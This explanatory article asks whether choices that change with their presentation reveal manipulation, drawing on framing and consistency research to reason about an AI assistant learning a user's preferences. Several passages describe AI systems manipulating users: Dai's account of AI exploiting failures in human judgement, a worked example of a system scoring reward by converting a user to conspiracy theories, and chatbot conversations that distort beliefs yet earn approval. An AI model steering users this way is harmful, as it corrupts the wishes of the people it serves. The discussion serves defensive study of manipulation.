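# Framing-dependent and inconsistent choices as evidence of manipulation

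## Why would a choice that changes with its presentation suggest manipulation?

People often choose differently when the same options are presented differently. For example, some evidence suggests that patients accept an operation more readily when the surgeon quotes a 90% survival rate than when the surgeon quotes a 10% fatality rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses this effect in relation to influence and consent. Such changes also matter to AI safety researchers because AI systems increasingly learn what people want from what they choose, and a choice may reflect the influence of whoever arranged it more than the wishes of the person who made it. One proposed warning sign of this influence is a choice that changes when only the presentation does.

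### What a system learns from a choice

Value learning means inferring what a person wants from their choices, statements or other behaviour, so that a system can act on it. The person whose wishes the system exists to serve is called its principal. Designers rely on inference because it is very hard to write down all of anyone's preferences. In inverse reinforcement learning, the best-known technical version, a program observes behaviour and infers the goals that would make it sensible. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that this method assumes the person already acts more or less optimally. They study people who are still learning to do so, and prove that inference succeeds in some of these settings but that no guarantee is possible in others.

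Commercial systems use cruder methods. A music service treats what a listener plays as a sign of what the listener likes, which economists call a revealed preference. The service could ask listeners instead, but Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, note that people may answer dishonestly and that a question's phrasing can sway the answer. Chatbot developers collect human judgements about which of two replies is better and train a second model to predict them. According to *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), this practice also relies on the assumption that users' choices reflect their true preferences.

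Suppose an AI assistant manages Maria's savings. One day, with her nephew in the room and a fund's fees in small print, she agrees to move her savings into the fund. On another day, when she is alone and sees the fees first, she declines. The fund, the fees and her savings are the same both times. An assistant that learned only from the first choice would conclude that Maria wants the fund and cares little about fees, and it would look for similar funds. If her nephew engineered her agreement, the assistant would be carrying out his wishes with her money. The better it learned, the more efficiently it would do so.

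### Corruption by accident and on purpose

Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, has described two ways in which AI systems could corrupt human values.

An AI could also distort human values by accident. Machine-learning systems fail on inputs unlike their training data, and they fail badly on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has tuned to provoke a wrong output. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be more robust. A well-meaning AI could give people power faster than their moral development can keep up, or offer them pleasures that parts of their motivation cannot resist. While sincerely trying to find out what people like most, it could seek out exactly the cases in which their judgement fails. Even when asked for help with a moral question, it could give an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

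*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) shows how an ordinary training objective can produce this. A reward function is a numerical description of what a person wants, and in the paper's model the AI system can change it. An imaginary user, Bob, wants no conspiracy theories in his natural state, but always wants them once the system has exposed him to some. Suppose the system scores each step by what Bob wants at that step. It loses 100 points for the first exposure, because Bob still objects, and gains 100 for every later one. After three steps the total is plus 100, and over any period longer than two steps the best strategy is to convert Bob and keep him converted. Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences does not solve the problem, because if he is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, it will keep him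 one.

Some field evidence on accidental manipulation exists, but it is indirect. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The most common severe problem, potential to distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of them. The classifiers found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They found no distorted value judgements, but this is only weakly reassuring, because a transcript seldom shows what someone valued beforehand, and a user who later regrets a decision may not return to the chat to say so. The user ratings are a bigger problem for value learning. In a separate set of user feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion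 received a higher share of approving ratings than the baseline. Sharma and colleagues allow that this may partly reflect a robust human wish to defer. Either way, a system that uses approval to measure what people want would count those conversations as successes.

The other problem Dai describes is deliberate corruption. In a world with many AI systems, some will serve other owners or nobody, and each owner gains by using AI to shift other people's values in a profitable direction, even if those people lose more than the owner gains. Value learning can provide the means to do this. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for learning individual preferences but concedes that a model that knows them would also know which framings are most likely to overcome a given person's resistance. Dai's November 2025 list of problems he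 wants researchers and policymakers to understand better, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, still includes intentional and unintentional manipulation of humans by AI.

He also argues that attack is easier than defence here, because attackers can measure their results. A manipulator only has to check whether the target now holds the desired values or acts in ways that benefit the manipulator, and a machine can optimise against such a simple test. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information and honest discussion, and nobody has a comparably simple test for that. Cutting a person off from all outside contact would keep manipulators away, but it would also end the conversations through which people improve their moral views. This imbalance explains much of the appeal of looking at changing choices, which a defender can at least observe and count.

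### Frames and kinds of influence

A frame is a feature of how a choice is presented (its wording, order, default, prominence or the alternatives shown beside it) that leaves the options themselves unchanged. A flip is a change in what a person chooses when the frame changes but the options do not. Salience is how strongly a feature of an option draws attention. Maria's fees are much less salient in small print than at the top of the page. Her two answers are a flip only if the small print stated the fees in full. If the seller had left them out, she would have been deciding on different information, and the complaint would be about the omission rather than the frame.

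Every choice has some frame, so the presence of a frame is not evidence of manipulation. A surgeon who gives both the survival and death rates must still give one first. Some defenders of "nudges", which are subtle, non-coercive influences meant to improve people's decisions, infer that choosing a frame on purpose cannot be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a passenger on a crowded subway train. He is bound to bump into people, but that does not entitle him to deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Whether a frame is suspicious therefore depends on who chose it and why.

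Manipulation is influence that exploits or bypasses a person's deliberation, rather than offering reasons, true information or an honest deal. Philosophers have no agreed definition. Some treat manipulation as influence that bypasses or damages reasoning, some as trickery that induces a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention, and some as pressure that falls short of coercion. Work on AI often adds secrecy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) lists covertness as one of four dimensions, along with incentives, intent and harm. Secrecy fits the small print well but the nephew less so, because nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss and most people would still call them manipulative.

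Coercion is influence by threat or pressure, and it can change a choice without changing the preference behind it. Kiener, in *Coercion*, defines it more narrowly, as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation leaves them alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". The distinction is blurred in practice. A nephew who lets it be known that he will sulk if refused makes refusing slightly unpleasant. Theories that treat manipulation as mild pressure would count this as manipulation, and a broad definition of coercion would count it as coercion.

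For an assistant trying to learn what Maria wants, how the influence affected her matters more than what it is called. The nephew might steer a single choice by making sure she doesn't notice the fees. She dislikes high fees as much as ever, but the dislike doesn't affect her decision. He might force the choice, for example by threatening to stop visiting, in which case she knows what she is agreeing to and would rather not. Or he might change the preference itself, working on her for months until she thinks that only timid people worry about fees. She would then want the fund whoever she was with and however it was presented. Franklin and colleagues warn that steering can turn into lasting change, because behaviour often comes before a preference and gives rise to it. After owning the fund for a year, Maria may have come to like owning it.

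### The case for watching what disappears

A manipulator influences a choice by controlling the conditions under which a person chooses, for example by picking the words, hiding the fees, or sitting in on the conversation. The manipulated choice depends on those conditions, so it should disappear when they are removed. A genuine preference should survive because the person holds it across settings. On this reasoning, an observer should offer the same options with and without the conditions that a suspected influencer controls, and be suspicious of any choice the person makes only under those conditions.

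The proposal requires little of the observer, who need not read anyone's mind or settle what manipulation is. Bypassed reasoning, trickery and pressure would all show up in the same way if the influence depends on its setting. The proposal also gives the defender a test nearly as simple as the attacker's. The direction of the change can be evidence too. If Maria agrees when the nephew is there and refuses when he isn't, and he stands to gain from the fund, the pattern is harder to put down to chance than an aimless change of mind would be, though the observer can't tell from her two answers whether he gains anything.

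*Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies a similar idea to gradual change. It compares how a person's preferences develop in contact with an AI system with how they would have developed if the system had followed a different "reference" policy, and proposes limits on how far and how fast the two may diverge. The reference is difficult to choose. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that the appropriate baseline depends on culture and context, and suggests that in education the comparison might be with a human tutor. Maria's case has the same difficulty on a small scale. The day she was alone was not free of influence, because somebody had decided to put the fees first.

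### Four explanations for Maria's answers

The proposal claims that manipulated choices disappear when the conditions that produced them are removed, and that genuine choices persist. The second claim is doubtful because people's ordinary choices often flip when nobody is manipulating them. Behaviour alone also cannot show why a particular choice flipped. Maria's two answers have at least four possible explanations, and her assistant should respond differently to each.

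One is *outside influence*. The nephew, or the seller who laid out the page, steered or pressed her into an agreement she would not otherwise have made. The assistant should then give less weight to what she said that afternoon and more to what she says when that influence is absent.

A choice can also be inconsistent because of *ordinary error*, without anyone having caused it. Maria may have skipped the small print because she was tired, and her nephew may only have dropped in for coffee. Her refusal could equally be the mistake, if seeing the fees at the top of the page made her give a modest charge too much weight, so the assistant cannot assume that the cautious answer is correct. Error and influence also overlap, because many manipulators succeed by exploiting mistakes that people make unprompted. Maria's lapse of attention may be identical whether or not somebody planned for it.

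Her change of mind may also be reasonable. Perhaps the nephew understands funds and has promised to watch this one, which makes it a safer purchase when he is involved. Perhaps she takes the prominent fees as a hint from the assistant that they are unusually high. In either case, the options look the same to an observer but differ in ways that matter to her. Both answers would then be sound, and an assistant that dismissed one as the product of manipulation would be overriding her judgment while trying to protect her.

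Finally, Maria may have *no settled preference*. She may never have thought about the fund before someone asked, and put together each answer from whatever was in front of her. Franklin and colleagues observe that people facing novel conflicts between their preferences often resolve them inconsistently, depending on their circumstances, their company and how the issue comes up. If so, the assistant has no earlier wish to recover, and choosing between her two answers means deciding which conditions should count. Better data may not be enough to settle that. Carroll and colleagues found that they could retell Bob's story so that the influence on him seemed welcome, without changing the mathematics.

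## How much does a changed choice reveal, given how often ordinary choices change?

A changed choice is evidence of manipulation only if manipulated people change their choices more often than other people do. To judge Maria's two answers, her assistant therefore needs a base rate for how often people change their choices when nobody is trying to steer them. Psychologists and economists have collected relevant figures for more than forty years, mostly for other purposes. The figures are high, and they are harder to apply to a single person than they look.

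### The disease problem

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the best-known experiment. University students were asked to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 students read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the first programme. Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths: 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the first programme, although saving 200 of 600 people is the same outcome as letting 400 die.

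Tversky and Kahneman propose that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point set by the wording, and that each further life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people then feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so people prefer the certain option to the gamble. Losing 400 feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, so they prefer the gamble when the same options are described as deaths.

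Real money does not remove such effects. In another experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, where one participant in ten played for the stakes, 42% preferred a 25% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $45. A different group saw the same odds described as a two-stage game. Players had a 75% chance of going out at the first stage with nothing. Those who reached the second stage would receive either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, depending on which they had chosen before the game began. In this version, 74% chose the $30. It seemed certain, although a player still had only a one-in-four chance of getting it.

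The disease problem has held up well in replications, but the original result was unusually large. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) summarises the later evidence. A meta-analysis of more than 40 studies using similar problems found that 63% of people chose the sure option when it was worded as a gain and 41% when it was worded as a loss, a gap of 22 percentage points compared with 50 in the original. A 2022 study by DeKay and colleagues systematically varied the stakes (human lives, money, animals or crops), the size of the numbers, the probabilities and the layout, and found an average gap of about 26 points. The largest test, by Im and Chen, drew on more than 100,000 people in 49 countries and found an effect size of 0.61, on a scale for comparing two percentages where the original result is about 1.05. If choices centre on an even split, 0.61 corresponds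 to roughly 65% against 35%.

Publication bias does not seem to explain these results. The Many Labs project counted every participating laboratory's result, significant or not, and found an effect about the same size as Im and Chen's. Other kinds of framing are weaker. Kühberger finds little consistent evidence that health or consumer messages work better when they stress losses instead of gains. Even among disease-type problems, the effect varies several-fold with the design, so there is no single base rate for framing that Maria's assistant could look up.

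### From groups to individuals

None of these percentages is the share of people who flip. In the 1981 experiment each student saw only one version of the problem, so nobody could flip. Even Kühberger overlooks this when he describes the roughly 75% who chose the expected option in each version as showing the effect and the other 25% as not showing it. Some of the 72% who chose the sure option when it was described as saving lives would no doubt have chosen it in the other version too.

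The group figures do limit how many people could flip, assuming everyone has a definite answer to each version. The 72% who would choose the sure option in the first version consist of people who would choose it in both and people who would flip in the predicted direction, from the sure option to the gamble. The 22% who would choose it in the second version consist of the same consistent choosers and people who would flip the opposite way. Predicted flips must therefore exceed opposite flips by 50 percentage points, so at least 50% of people would flip in the predicted direction. At most 72% would, if nobody chose the sure option both times and 22% flipped the opposite way.

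The pooled figures from later studies allow a much wider range. With 63% of people choosing the sure option under one wording and 41% under the other, between 22% and 59% would flip in the predicted direction. At the top of that range, another 37% would flip the opposite way, and hardly anybody would be consistent. Suppose instead that people have no settled preference and each answer is like the toss of a weighted coin, with those same chances of landing on the sure option. Then about 37% would flip in the predicted direction and 15% in the opposite one, so just over half would change their answer. The same two percentages can therefore arise whether a minority is susceptible to the wording or almost everyone wavers. These two cases would call for very different treatment of Maria, and an observer can tell them apart only by asking the same people more than once.

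### A tax that shoppers knew about

*Salience and Taxation* (Chetty, Looney and Kroft, 2009) reports an experiment that is closer to the fees in Maria's small print than choices about hypothetical diseases are. In most American shops, the shelf price leaves out sales tax, which the cashier adds at the till. For three weeks in early 2006, the researchers added tags to about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants in a Californian supermarket, showing the price before and after the local tax of 7.375%. The tags did not change the amount shoppers would pay.

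Sales of the tagged products fell by about 8% relative to both untagged products in the same aisle and toiletries in two similar stores nearby. Demand for these products usually falls by 1% to 1.5% for every 1% rise in price, so if shoppers normally ignored the tax altogether, making them notice it should cut sales by roughly 7% to 11%. The actual fall was within that range, and Chetty and colleagues conclude that most shoppers do not normally take the tax into account. When they surveyed customers, the median shopper correctly said whether tax applied to seven products out of eight, so people knew about the tax but did not think of it while choosing.

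Chetty and colleagues acknowledge that the 750 new tags could have put customers off the aisle simply by being there, so they also looked at beer sales across American states from 1970 to 2003. Beer carries an excise tax, which is part of the shelf price, and usually a sales tax, which is not. Increases in the excise tax reduced consumption about ten times as much as similar increases in the sales tax, and the difference persisted over time. In *Attention Variation and Welfare*, Taubinsky and Rees-Jones replicated the average under-reaction in an online shopping experiment with 2,998 consumers, and they argue that differences between individuals matter a great deal in calculating its costs.

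Like the figures in the disease problem, the supermarket figure is a total. An 8% fall means that at least that share of purchases depended on the tax being out of sight, but it doesn't identify which shoppers made them. The experiment also complicates the idea of an unmanipulated choice, because a frame can benefit someone who knows that it does but didn't set out to manipulate anyone. Leaving the tax off the shelf is a common convention that no single shop invented. Yet the chain's managers expected tags showing the tax to reduce sales, and they asked the researchers to limit the experiment to three weeks and to products that were not leading sellers.

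### Inconsistency when the presentation stays the same

People also contradict themselves when nobody changes the frame. Economists test for this by checking whether a person's choices could all come from a single ranking of the options. If someone picks one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If she later picks the second when the first would have cost her less, no stable ranking can explain both choices.

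Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran this test on 1,182 adults recruited from a panel representative of Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each participant made 25 decisions about how to divide points between a blue and a red account. For each decision, the computer randomly drew a line of possible divisions, which fixed how many blue points the participant had to give up for each red one. After each choice, the computer picked one of the two accounts with equal probability, and the points in it became the earnings for that round. At the end, it paid out one round in money.

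In an invented example, a participant can have up to 100 blue points, up to 50 red, or any mixture in proportion. She takes 20 blue and 40 red. On another line the limits are reversed, and she takes 40 blue and 20 red. Her choices conflict because each time she passed over the bundle she chose on the other line, even though it would have used only 80% of her budget. If both budgets had been 20% smaller, the conflict would disappear, because the bundle she passed over would have used the whole budget, with no points to spare. Her score is therefore 0.80.

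This score is the critical cost efficiency index. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the choices contain no conflict. A score below 1 shows how much an analyst must shrink the budgets to remove every conflict, and the Dutch participants' average of 0.881 means a reduction of about 12%. Choi and colleagues report in an appendix that only 22.8% of participants made all 25 decisions without a conflict. Another common threshold, for calling someone nearly consistent, is 0.95, and 45.2% scored above it. The participants were still far more consistent than simulated ones who chose at random, who averaged 0.659.

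More than three-quarters of ordinary adults contradicted themselves at least once in a short session in which nobody was trying to influence them. These violations are not strictly flips, because the budgets changed from round to round while the presentation stayed the same. But they show that people can choose inconsistently without a change of frame. An observer who changes a frame and sees a different choice therefore cannot attribute the whole difference to the frame, because some people would have answered differently if asked twice in the same way. Choi and colleagues list several possible causes of the inconsistency, including slips in carrying out an intended choice, simple rules adopted to save effort, and influences on preference that the experiment did not record.

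Older and poorer participants were also less consistent. Removing the inconsistencies from older participants' choices required cutting their budgets by an average of 5.1 percentage points more than for younger participants. The difference between low-income and high-income participants was 3.3 points. An assistant that treated inconsistency as a sign of manipulation would probably raise more false alarms about older and poorer users.

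### A deliberate attempt to make people flip

To judge how strongly a changed choice suggests manipulation, an observer needs to know how often people change comparable choices when someone is steering them and how often they do so when nobody is. *Choosing an Inferior Alternative* (Russo, Carlson and Meloy, 2006) comes close to providing both rates by questioning the same people twice.

In the first session, each participant chose between two restaurants using lists of their features. The participant then adjusted a third restaurant until it was exactly as attractive as the rejected one. This gave the researchers a new pair, the chosen restaurant and the adjusted one, in which the participant's answers implied that the chosen restaurant was better.

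Two weeks later, the researchers tried to make participants choose the inferior restaurant by changing the order of the information, a method Perfors describes in *Making bad choices, again*. They ordered the features separately for each person, starting with the one that most favoured the inferior restaurant, to put it in the lead, and ending with the one that favoured it second most, so that it would be fresh in memory. In between, they paired the better restaurant's strongest points with weak or neutral ones. Once an option is ahead, people commonly interpret new information as more favourable to it than they otherwise would, and the technique exploits this habit.

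With this tailored order, 62% (61% according to Perfors) chose the restaurant that their own earlier answers had ranked lower, compared with 41% in a control choice where the researchers favoured neither restaurant. Russo and colleagues found that people who chose the lower-ranked restaurant were just as confident as those who chose the higher-ranked one, and that people's reports of whether they had distorted the information were unrelated to how much they had distorted it. Asking Maria whether she felt steered, or how sure she was, might therefore add little.

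A LessWrong forum post, also called *Choosing an Inferior Alternative*, argues that the 41% is the more alarming number. The paper treats it as reassuring because it is below the 50% that random choice would produce. According to the post, the right comparison is with people who stick to their earlier preference, and by that standard ordinary change was about twice as large as the 21 points that deliberate steering added.

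The 41% figure may be too high for decisions like Maria's. As a commenter on the post pointed out, people reasonably want different restaurants on different days. The matching step also adds error, because a participant who adjusted the third restaurant a little too generously may have made it better than the original winner. It is also unclear when participants made the control choice. The post assumes that two weeks passed before it, but a summary by the Stanford Center on Longevity places it in the first session. The figures come from a setting in which preferences were probably weak, so they are best taken as an example of how to do the calculation.

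### What one flip is worth

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. For a flip, it is the probability that a manipulated person flips divided by the probability that an unmanipulated person does. On Russo and colleagues' figures it is 62% divided by 41%, or about 1.5. An observer uses it by starting from the odds of manipulation before seeing the flip and multiplying:

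odds after the flip = odds before the flip × likelihood ratio

Suppose the assistant puts the chance that somebody is manipulating Maria at 5%, based on what it knows about her circumstances. The odds are then 1 to 19. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of about 1 to 12.7, a probability of a little over 7%.

Suppose 1,000 people are in Maria's position. Fifty of them are being manipulated, and 31 of those flip. Of the other 950, about 390 also flip. An assistant that raised the alarm at every flip would do so about 421 times and be right 31 times. The absence of a flip is similarly weak evidence, lowering the probability of manipulation from 5% to about 3%.

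More effective manipulation would not make a flip much stronger evidence, because unmanipulated people often flip too. Even if manipulation made everybody flip, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 1 divided by the rate at which unmanipulated people flip. At a rate of 41%, that limit is about 2.4, which would raise the assistant's estimate of the probability of manipulation from 5% to 11%. Raising it from 5% to 50% would take a ratio of 19, which a single flip can provide only if no more than about 1 in 19 unmanipulated people flip.

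A changed choice is stronger evidence of manipulation when people rarely change that kind of choice on their own. If only 10% of people changed their minds about an investment without any steering, and steering added the same 21 points as in the restaurant study, a change would be 3.1 times as likely with steering as without it. The probability of manipulation would then rise to about 14%, which still makes it by far the less likely explanation.

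### Why more flips may add almost nothing

One changed choice is slight evidence that Maria was manipulated, and testing her again may not add much. Several changes would add up to strong evidence if each were a separate piece of evidence, but people differ in how easily a frame sways them. Three changes from Maria may show only that she is easily swayed.

These numbers are invented for illustration. Half of unmanipulated people are susceptible and switch choices 80% of the time when the frame changes. The other half are steady and switch 10% of the time. Manipulated people switch 80% of the time. The observer does not know which kind of person Maria is.

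An unmanipulated person picked at random flips 45% of the time, the average of 80% for susceptible people and 10% for steady ones. A manipulated person flips 80% of the time, so one flip has a likelihood ratio of 80/45, or about 1.8. An observer who treats three flips as independent would cube the unrounded ratio and get about 5.6. That is too high, because all three flips come from one person, who if unmanipulated is either susceptible or steady throughout. The probability of three flips is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%, for a manipulated person and for an unmanipulated susceptible one, but only 0.1% for a steady person. The average for unmanipulated people is therefore 25.65%, and the correct ratio is 51.2/25.65, or just under 2.0.

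The general formula for this example, where *n* is the number of flips in a row, is

ratio = 2 / (1 + (1/8)ⁿ)

The second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero as the number of flips grows, so the ratio approaches 2 but never exceeds it. The table shows the effect for an assistant that starts at 5%.

| Flips in a row | Ratio if treated as independent | Correct ratio | Probability of manipulation if treated as independent | Correct probability |
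|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 3.2 | 1.97 | 14% | 9% |
| 3 | 5.6 | 2.0 | 23% | 10% |
| 10 | 315 | 2.0 | 94% | 10% |

After ten flips, the careless assistant is almost certain that someone is manipulating Maria, while the careful one has hardly changed its estimate since the first flip. The flips leave almost no doubt that Maria isn't one of the steady people. But under either remaining explanation she would flip 80% of the time, so an eleventh flip can't favour one over the other.

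Repeated flips can multiply the odds of manipulation only up to a ceiling, which depends on how many unmanipulated people flip as readily as manipulated ones. The ceiling is 2 if half do and 5 if a fifth do, and a factor of 5 would raise the assistant's estimate from 5% to about 21%. There is no ceiling only if manipulated people flip more often than even the most susceptible unmanipulated people, and the estimate can still rise slowly. If manipulated people flip 95% of the time and the susceptible half of unmanipulated people flip 80% of the time, the assistant would need 14 flips in a row to get from 5% to 50%.

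The size of the susceptible group remains unclear. The two-group experiments cannot measure it, for the reason given above, and Kühberger concludes that studies of thinking style, risk tolerance and numerical skill have found no consistent way to predict who will respond to a frame.

Repeated testing is better at lowering suspicion than at raising it. In the same invented example, less than 1% of manipulated people would get through three tests without flipping, compared with 37% of unmanipulated people. Three steady answers would therefore lower the probability of manipulation from 5% to about 0.1%. They would not be reassuring if a nephew had changed the preference itself.

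### What would make a flip more informative

A record of Maria's past choices would help most, because the ceiling comes from not knowing whether she is steady or susceptible. If the assistant knows she is steady, it can compare the 80% with 10% instead of 45%. One flip then has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises the probability of manipulation from 5% to about 30%. Three flips raise it to 96%. A short record is enough if people really do fall into two such distinct groups. Three earlier comparisons without a flip would make it about 90 times as likely that Maria is steady as that she is susceptible. If she flips 80% of the time even without manipulation, a new flip is no evidence of it.

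The assistant must have gathered this record when the suspected manipulator had no influence, or it will mistake the results of manipulation for Maria's normal behaviour. The earlier choices must also resemble the present one, because the effect of framing varies widely between tasks. The ratio of 8 assumes that the manipulator can sway a steady person as easily as anybody else. If someone who resists ordinary changes of wording also resists the nephew and would flip only 30% of the time under his influence, the ratio falls to 3.

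The direction of the flips can also help. Suppose the assistant has no record to go on and sees three flips, each towards an option that profits the suspected manipulator. If innocent flips would favour him half the time, three in a row would do so one time in eight. If manipulated flips always favour him, the likelihood ratio rises from 2 to 16, which is enough to raise a 5% prior probability of manipulation to about 46%. Each further flip in his favour doubles the ratio, without limit.

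This works only if innocent flips could have gone either way, and frames often push choices in one direction no matter who arranged them. In the 1981 disease problem, at least 50% of people would have moved from the sure option to the gamble, and at most 22% from the gamble to the sure option. Every purchase that depended on leaving sales tax off the shelf price benefited the supermarket, though the supermarket did not create that convention. If small print makes people overlook fees, every flip it causes will benefit whoever collects the fees. The assistant should ask whether the same frame would have pushed Maria the same way if the nephew had nothing to do with it.

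The assistant should also decide whose interests it is checking before it looks at the results. Suppose five people stand to gain from Maria's decisions, each from a different set of options, and every flip has an even chance of favouring each of them. If the assistant looks for a beneficiary only after seeing three innocent flips, there is about a 49% chance that it will find someone who gains from all three.

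Finally, the observer can choose a test in which people who haven't been manipulated rarely go wrong. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The most common combination, chosen by 73%, was the sure gain with the risky loss. Together, those choices amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in both cases. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the two combined gambles to another 86 people, all of them chose the better one, so the base rate of this error fell from 73% to zero.

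The popular choice in the first presentation would be almost no evidence of manipulation, because most people made it unprompted. The same choice would be much stronger evidence in the second presentation, where the true rate of innocent mistakes is unlikely to be above about 3.4%, even allowing for the small sample. If half of manipulated people would make that choice, it would be about 15 or more times as likely with manipulation as without it, and seeing it once could raise the assistant's estimated probability of manipulation from 5% to around 44%.

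For less clear-cut decisions, giving people both descriptions at once may reduce innocent changes of choice. Kühberger cites an experiment by Druckman in which the sure option stated both that 200 people would be saved and that 400 would die, and the framing effect disappeared. It is unclear whether this happened because the option used both words or because it gave both numbers. Maria's assistant could do something similar by showing her the fees as a percentage and as a sum of money, beside the expected return, every time it asks. If her answer still varied from day to day, differences in wording or prominence would no longer easily explain it. She might still have a good reason to change her answer, such as having learned something in between, and finding the cause would take a controlled comparison.

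## Can a choice that changes with its presentation be reasonable?

If people can have a good reason to answer differently when the presentation changes, some changed answers are neither mistakes nor signs of manipulation. Decision theorists have mostly denied that such reasons exist, but psychologists and philosophers have challenged them over the past two decades. Who is right affects what an observer may conclude from Maria's two answers.

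### The rule that framing should not matter

The view that such a choice cannot be reasonable rests on the extensionality principle, also called invariance. Bermúdez (2022) states it in *Rational framing effects*: "Preferences, values, and decisions should be unaffected by how outcomes are framed." An operation that 90% of patients survive is the same as one that kills 10% of them. A patient who accepts it under one description and refuses it under the other has valued the same thing in two ways, so at least one of the valuations must be wrong. By this principle, every framing effect is an error. Tversky and Kahneman called the principle "normatively indispensable" in 1986. They concluded that, because people constantly violate it, no theory could both describe how people choose and prescribe how they should choose.

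Some evidence supports the principle. People in framing experiments typically give up the inconsistency when someone points out that the two descriptions are equivalent, which suggests that they regard it as a mistake. In financial experiments, framing usually leaves participants with less money. If the principle always held, Maria's assistant could treat her change of answer as proof that at least one answer was mistaken, but it still would not know which one or whether anyone had caused the mistake.

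### What a choice of words gives away

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that the principle relies on the wrong idea of sameness. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if neither can be true without the other. They are information equivalent if a listener can learn nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. "90% survive" and "10% die" are logically equivalent but often not information equivalent, because surgeons do not pick their words at random. Sher and McKenzie use the term "information leakage" for what a listener can learn from the choice of wording.

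It is easy to miss because everything that follows from "90% survive" also follows from "10% die". But a patient never receives the bare fact. She learns that the surgeon said it, and the surgeon's saying one sentence is a different event from his saying the other. Suppose C is some background fact that matters to her, for example that this operation is safer than most. If surgeons are more likely to use frame A when C is true than when it is false, and B is the only other frame available, then it follows from Bayes' theorem that hearing A should make her more confident of C than hearing B would:

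if P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C), then P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

Speakers do choose their words in this way. *Framing effects and rationality* describes an experiment in which each participant rolled a six-sided die six times and reported the result. Some had a die with five black sides and one white, and others had the reverse. The dice were secretly weighted, so that a mostly black die could easily land on white. When black and white came up three times each, 83% of participants with a mostly white die reported how often black had come up, but only 36% of those with a mostly black die did. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than they would expect from the look of the die.

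A listener who cannot see the die can use this to judge which colour is rarer. Suppose she starts out thinking that either colour is equally likely to be rarer. If she hears "black three times out of six", she should raise the probability that black is rarer to about 70% (83 / (83 + 36)). If she hears "white three times out of six", she should lower it to about 21%. Both reports are true and describe the same rolls, but they justify different beliefs about the die.

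Listeners also pick up such hints without trying. Sher and McKenzie gave participants one full glass of water and one empty one. Supposedly as a warm-up, they asked some participants to pour water from one glass to the other and put "a half-empty cup" on a marked square, and asked others for "a half-full cup". Those asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to supply the glass that had started out full. The same pattern appeared with glasses a quarter and three-quarters full, and follow-up questionnaires indicated that participants had not guessed the experiment's purpose.

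Levy (2022), in *Framing provides reasons*, compares a frame to implicit testimony, which a rational listener may take into account as she would a spoken recommendation. On this account, a patient who does not know the usual survival rate has reason to be somewhat more hopeful when the surgeon talks about survival.

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, extend the idea to defaults and to the alternatives shown beside an option. When they asked people to imagine setting a state's organ donation policy, those willing to donate were much more likely to make donation the default. Other participants, who were told that policymakers had chosen that default, inferred that the policymakers approved of donating.

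In a study of hiring, one candidate had better grades but had written 10 programs in a language unfamiliar to the participants, while the other had written 70. Participants who saw only one candidate offered the one with better grades a higher salary on average, but those who saw both offered more to the experienced programmer. An employer who has never heard of the language can't tell whether 70 programs is a lot until she sees a candidate who has written 10.

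People may prefer beef labelled "75% lean" to beef labelled "25% fat" simply because "lean" has pleasanter associations, which would be no reason to pay more. Leong (2017) contrasts this older account with information leakage, in which people draw conclusions from the choice of wording. The two accounts differ over what should happen when people can no longer draw those conclusions. McKenzie and colleagues report that blocking such inferences weakens the framing effect, so inference causes at least part of it. Association may explain the rest, and Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) still present the two as competing explanations.

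Sher and McKenzie claim only that leaked information justifies the direction in which people shift, which leaves open whether they shift too far. They also said they did not know whether leakage was important in the disease problem. It might be, since the framing effect disappeared in Druckman's experiment when the sure option was described in full. Grüne-Yanoff (2016), in *Framing*, suggests that people may read the partial description as a recommendation.

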